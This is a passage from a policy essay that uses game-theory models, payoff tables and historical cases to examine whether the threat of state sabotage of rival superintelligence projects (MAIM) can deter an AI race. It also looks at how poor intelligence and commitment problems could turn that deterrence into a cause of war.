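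The threat of sabotage works only if the leader in the race would rather stop than be attacked. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to the leader, which has a 50% chance of getting it if nobody interferes. An attack that works 60% of the time cuts that chance to 20%, so continuing is worth 20 points. Subtracting 20 points for the risk of war and 5 for repairs lowers that to −5. Stopping is worth 20 points, because the leader can still profit from ordinary AI. A leader that is certain it would be attacked will therefore stop, and no attack takes place.

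The table compares this case with two others. Mild hacking works only 20% of the time, directly takes 1 point from each side and has a 2% chance of starting a war.

| | Strong attack, 10% war risk | Strong attack, 20% war risk | Mild hacking, 2% war risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's expected gain from attacking | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Follower's expected cost | 22 | 42 | 5 |
| Does the follower attack if the leader continues? | Yes | No | Yes |
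| Value to the leader of continuing | −5 | 50 | 35 |
| Value to the leader of stopping | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Result | Leader stops | Leader continues undisturbed | Leader continues despite the hacking |

MAIM works as intended when a strong attack has a 10% risk of war. At 20%, the threat is not credible, which is what the RAND researchers expect of threats to bomb data centers. Mild hacking leads to something like the deadlock in *AI 2027*, where sabotage is worth doing but doesn't persuade anyone to stop racing.

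MAIM therefore needs attacks that are damaging enough to change the leader's mind but safe enough for the follower to risk. Even with no risk of war, an attack in this example would have to succeed more than half the time to make the leader stop.

### The "Jackpot Jinx"

According to the "Jackpot Jinx" argument, MAIM cannot be stable because superintelligence, unlike nuclear war, might bring an unlimited reward. Sabotage would only delay or damage a project, so a state would always do better by pursuing superintelligence than by holding back. It would also do better by attacking a rival than by holding back. MAIM would therefore have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own.

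That conclusion is too strong. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices and finite payoffs has at least one equilibrium, although the players may have to choose at random. If racing were always the best choice, both sides racing would be an equilibrium. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that the equilibrium might be terrible.

The argument also depends heavily on treating the prize as infinite. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss, so nothing could deter anyone, not even guaranteed nuclear retaliation. The argument also includes the possibility that the loser might do almost as well as the winner. A follower that believed this would have little reason to attack.

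A large prize, even a finite one, can make MAIM fail as a deterrent. In the model above, a leader who is certain of an attack will continue anyway if superintelligence is worth more than 225 points to it, slightly more than the 200 it would lose in a war. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure every disease and secure the country forever might well value it that highly.

In "The Manhattan Trap," Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, according to a summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They argue that the race would raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

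*Against racing to AGI* shows that the case for racing depends on the payoffs assumed. In its example, each state gets 3 points if neither races, and a state gets 0 if only its rival races. Supporters of racing would give 4 points to a state that races alone and 2 to each state if both race, so racing is always the better choice. The paper lowers the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

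This is barely true, because with the revised payoffs, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state that even slightly doubts its rival will hold back should still race.

The threat of sabotage could change that by lowering the payoff from racing alone. Suppose that payoff falls to 1 point. Racing is then worth 1 point whatever the rival does, while holding back is worth 3 points if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races. Each state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. If a state that held back could also stop a racing rival, and so got 2 points instead of 0, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

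The version with the one-in-three threshold is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has one equilibrium in which both sides cooperate and another in which neither does. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, mutual assured destruction is also a stag hunt under certain assumptions. MAIM can therefore have a stable equilibrium, but it may also have a bad one, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* similarly points out that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it.

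The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a better case against deterrence, because it doesn't assume that winning the race is infinitely valuable. It argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, since certain defeat seems worse. But defeat is certain only if a state that holds back can't stop one that races, so this otherwise strong argument is much weaker if sabotage works.

### How a deterrent becomes a cause of war

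When MAIM succeeds, the leader knows that it will be attacked if it continues and safe if it stops. Poor visibility weakens both beliefs. Suppose the follower's spies recognize a continuing project only 60% of the time and mistake a stopped one for a continuing one 30% of the time, and the follower attacks whenever they report that the project is continuing. If the follower attacks after the leader has stopped, the leader loses 25 points from repairs and the risk of war.

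| | If the follower attacks | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader continues | −5 (60% chance) | 50 (40% chance) | 17 |
| Leader stops | −5 (30% chance) | 20 (70% chance) | 12.5 |

The leader now does better by continuing. With perfect visibility nobody would have attacked, but now there is a 60% chance of an attack and a 6% chance that it starts a war.

Better weapons can make poor visibility more dangerous. If an attack works 60% of the time, the follower needs to be about 73% sure that the leader is making a real bid before attacking is worthwhile. If it works 90% of the time, the follower needs to be only 49% sure. The better cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would therefore make it more tempting to attack a harmless project, unless intelligence improves too.

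The leader must also believe the threat. If it knows it will be safe once it stops, it will stop only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 55%. Warnings may not convince it, because a bluffing government would give the same ones. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

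Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan is even closer to the AI case. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they didn't think Japan would dare attack. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese couldn't explain why their chances were so good without revealing their plans. A government with a secret way into its rival's data centers would have the same problem. Warnings that require some sacrifice, such as mobilizing troops, are more convincing, but they can start the war they are meant to prevent.

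Fearon's commitment problem also affects a leader who is considering stopping. Stopping is worth 20 points only if the follower doesn't use the pause to win the race itself. If the follower winning is worth −100 points to the leader and has probability *r*, stopping is worth 20 − 120*r* on average. Once *r* is above about 21%, the leader will continue even if it is certain it will be attacked. The follower then carries out its threat, with a 10% risk of war, even though neither side doubted the other's resolve. Inspections would help by showing the leader that the follower had stopped too.

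If the chance to attack will soon pass, the follower has no time to find out whether the leader is making a real bid. Suppose the follower is 75% sure that the bid is real and could learn the truth by waiting six months. Attacking now would gain an expected 22.5 points and lose 22, for a net gain of only half a point. If an attack would work just as well later, the follower should wait and attack only if the bid turns out to be real, for an expected net gain of 0.75 × (30 − 22), or 6 points.

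Now suppose the leader is moving its project into bunkers, so that in six months an attack would work only 20% of the time. Even against a real bid, the follower would then gain 10 points and lose 22 by attacking. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, and the follower attacks at once. There is a one-in-four chance that it attacks a harmless project, and a leader who had already decided to stop would have no time to prove it.
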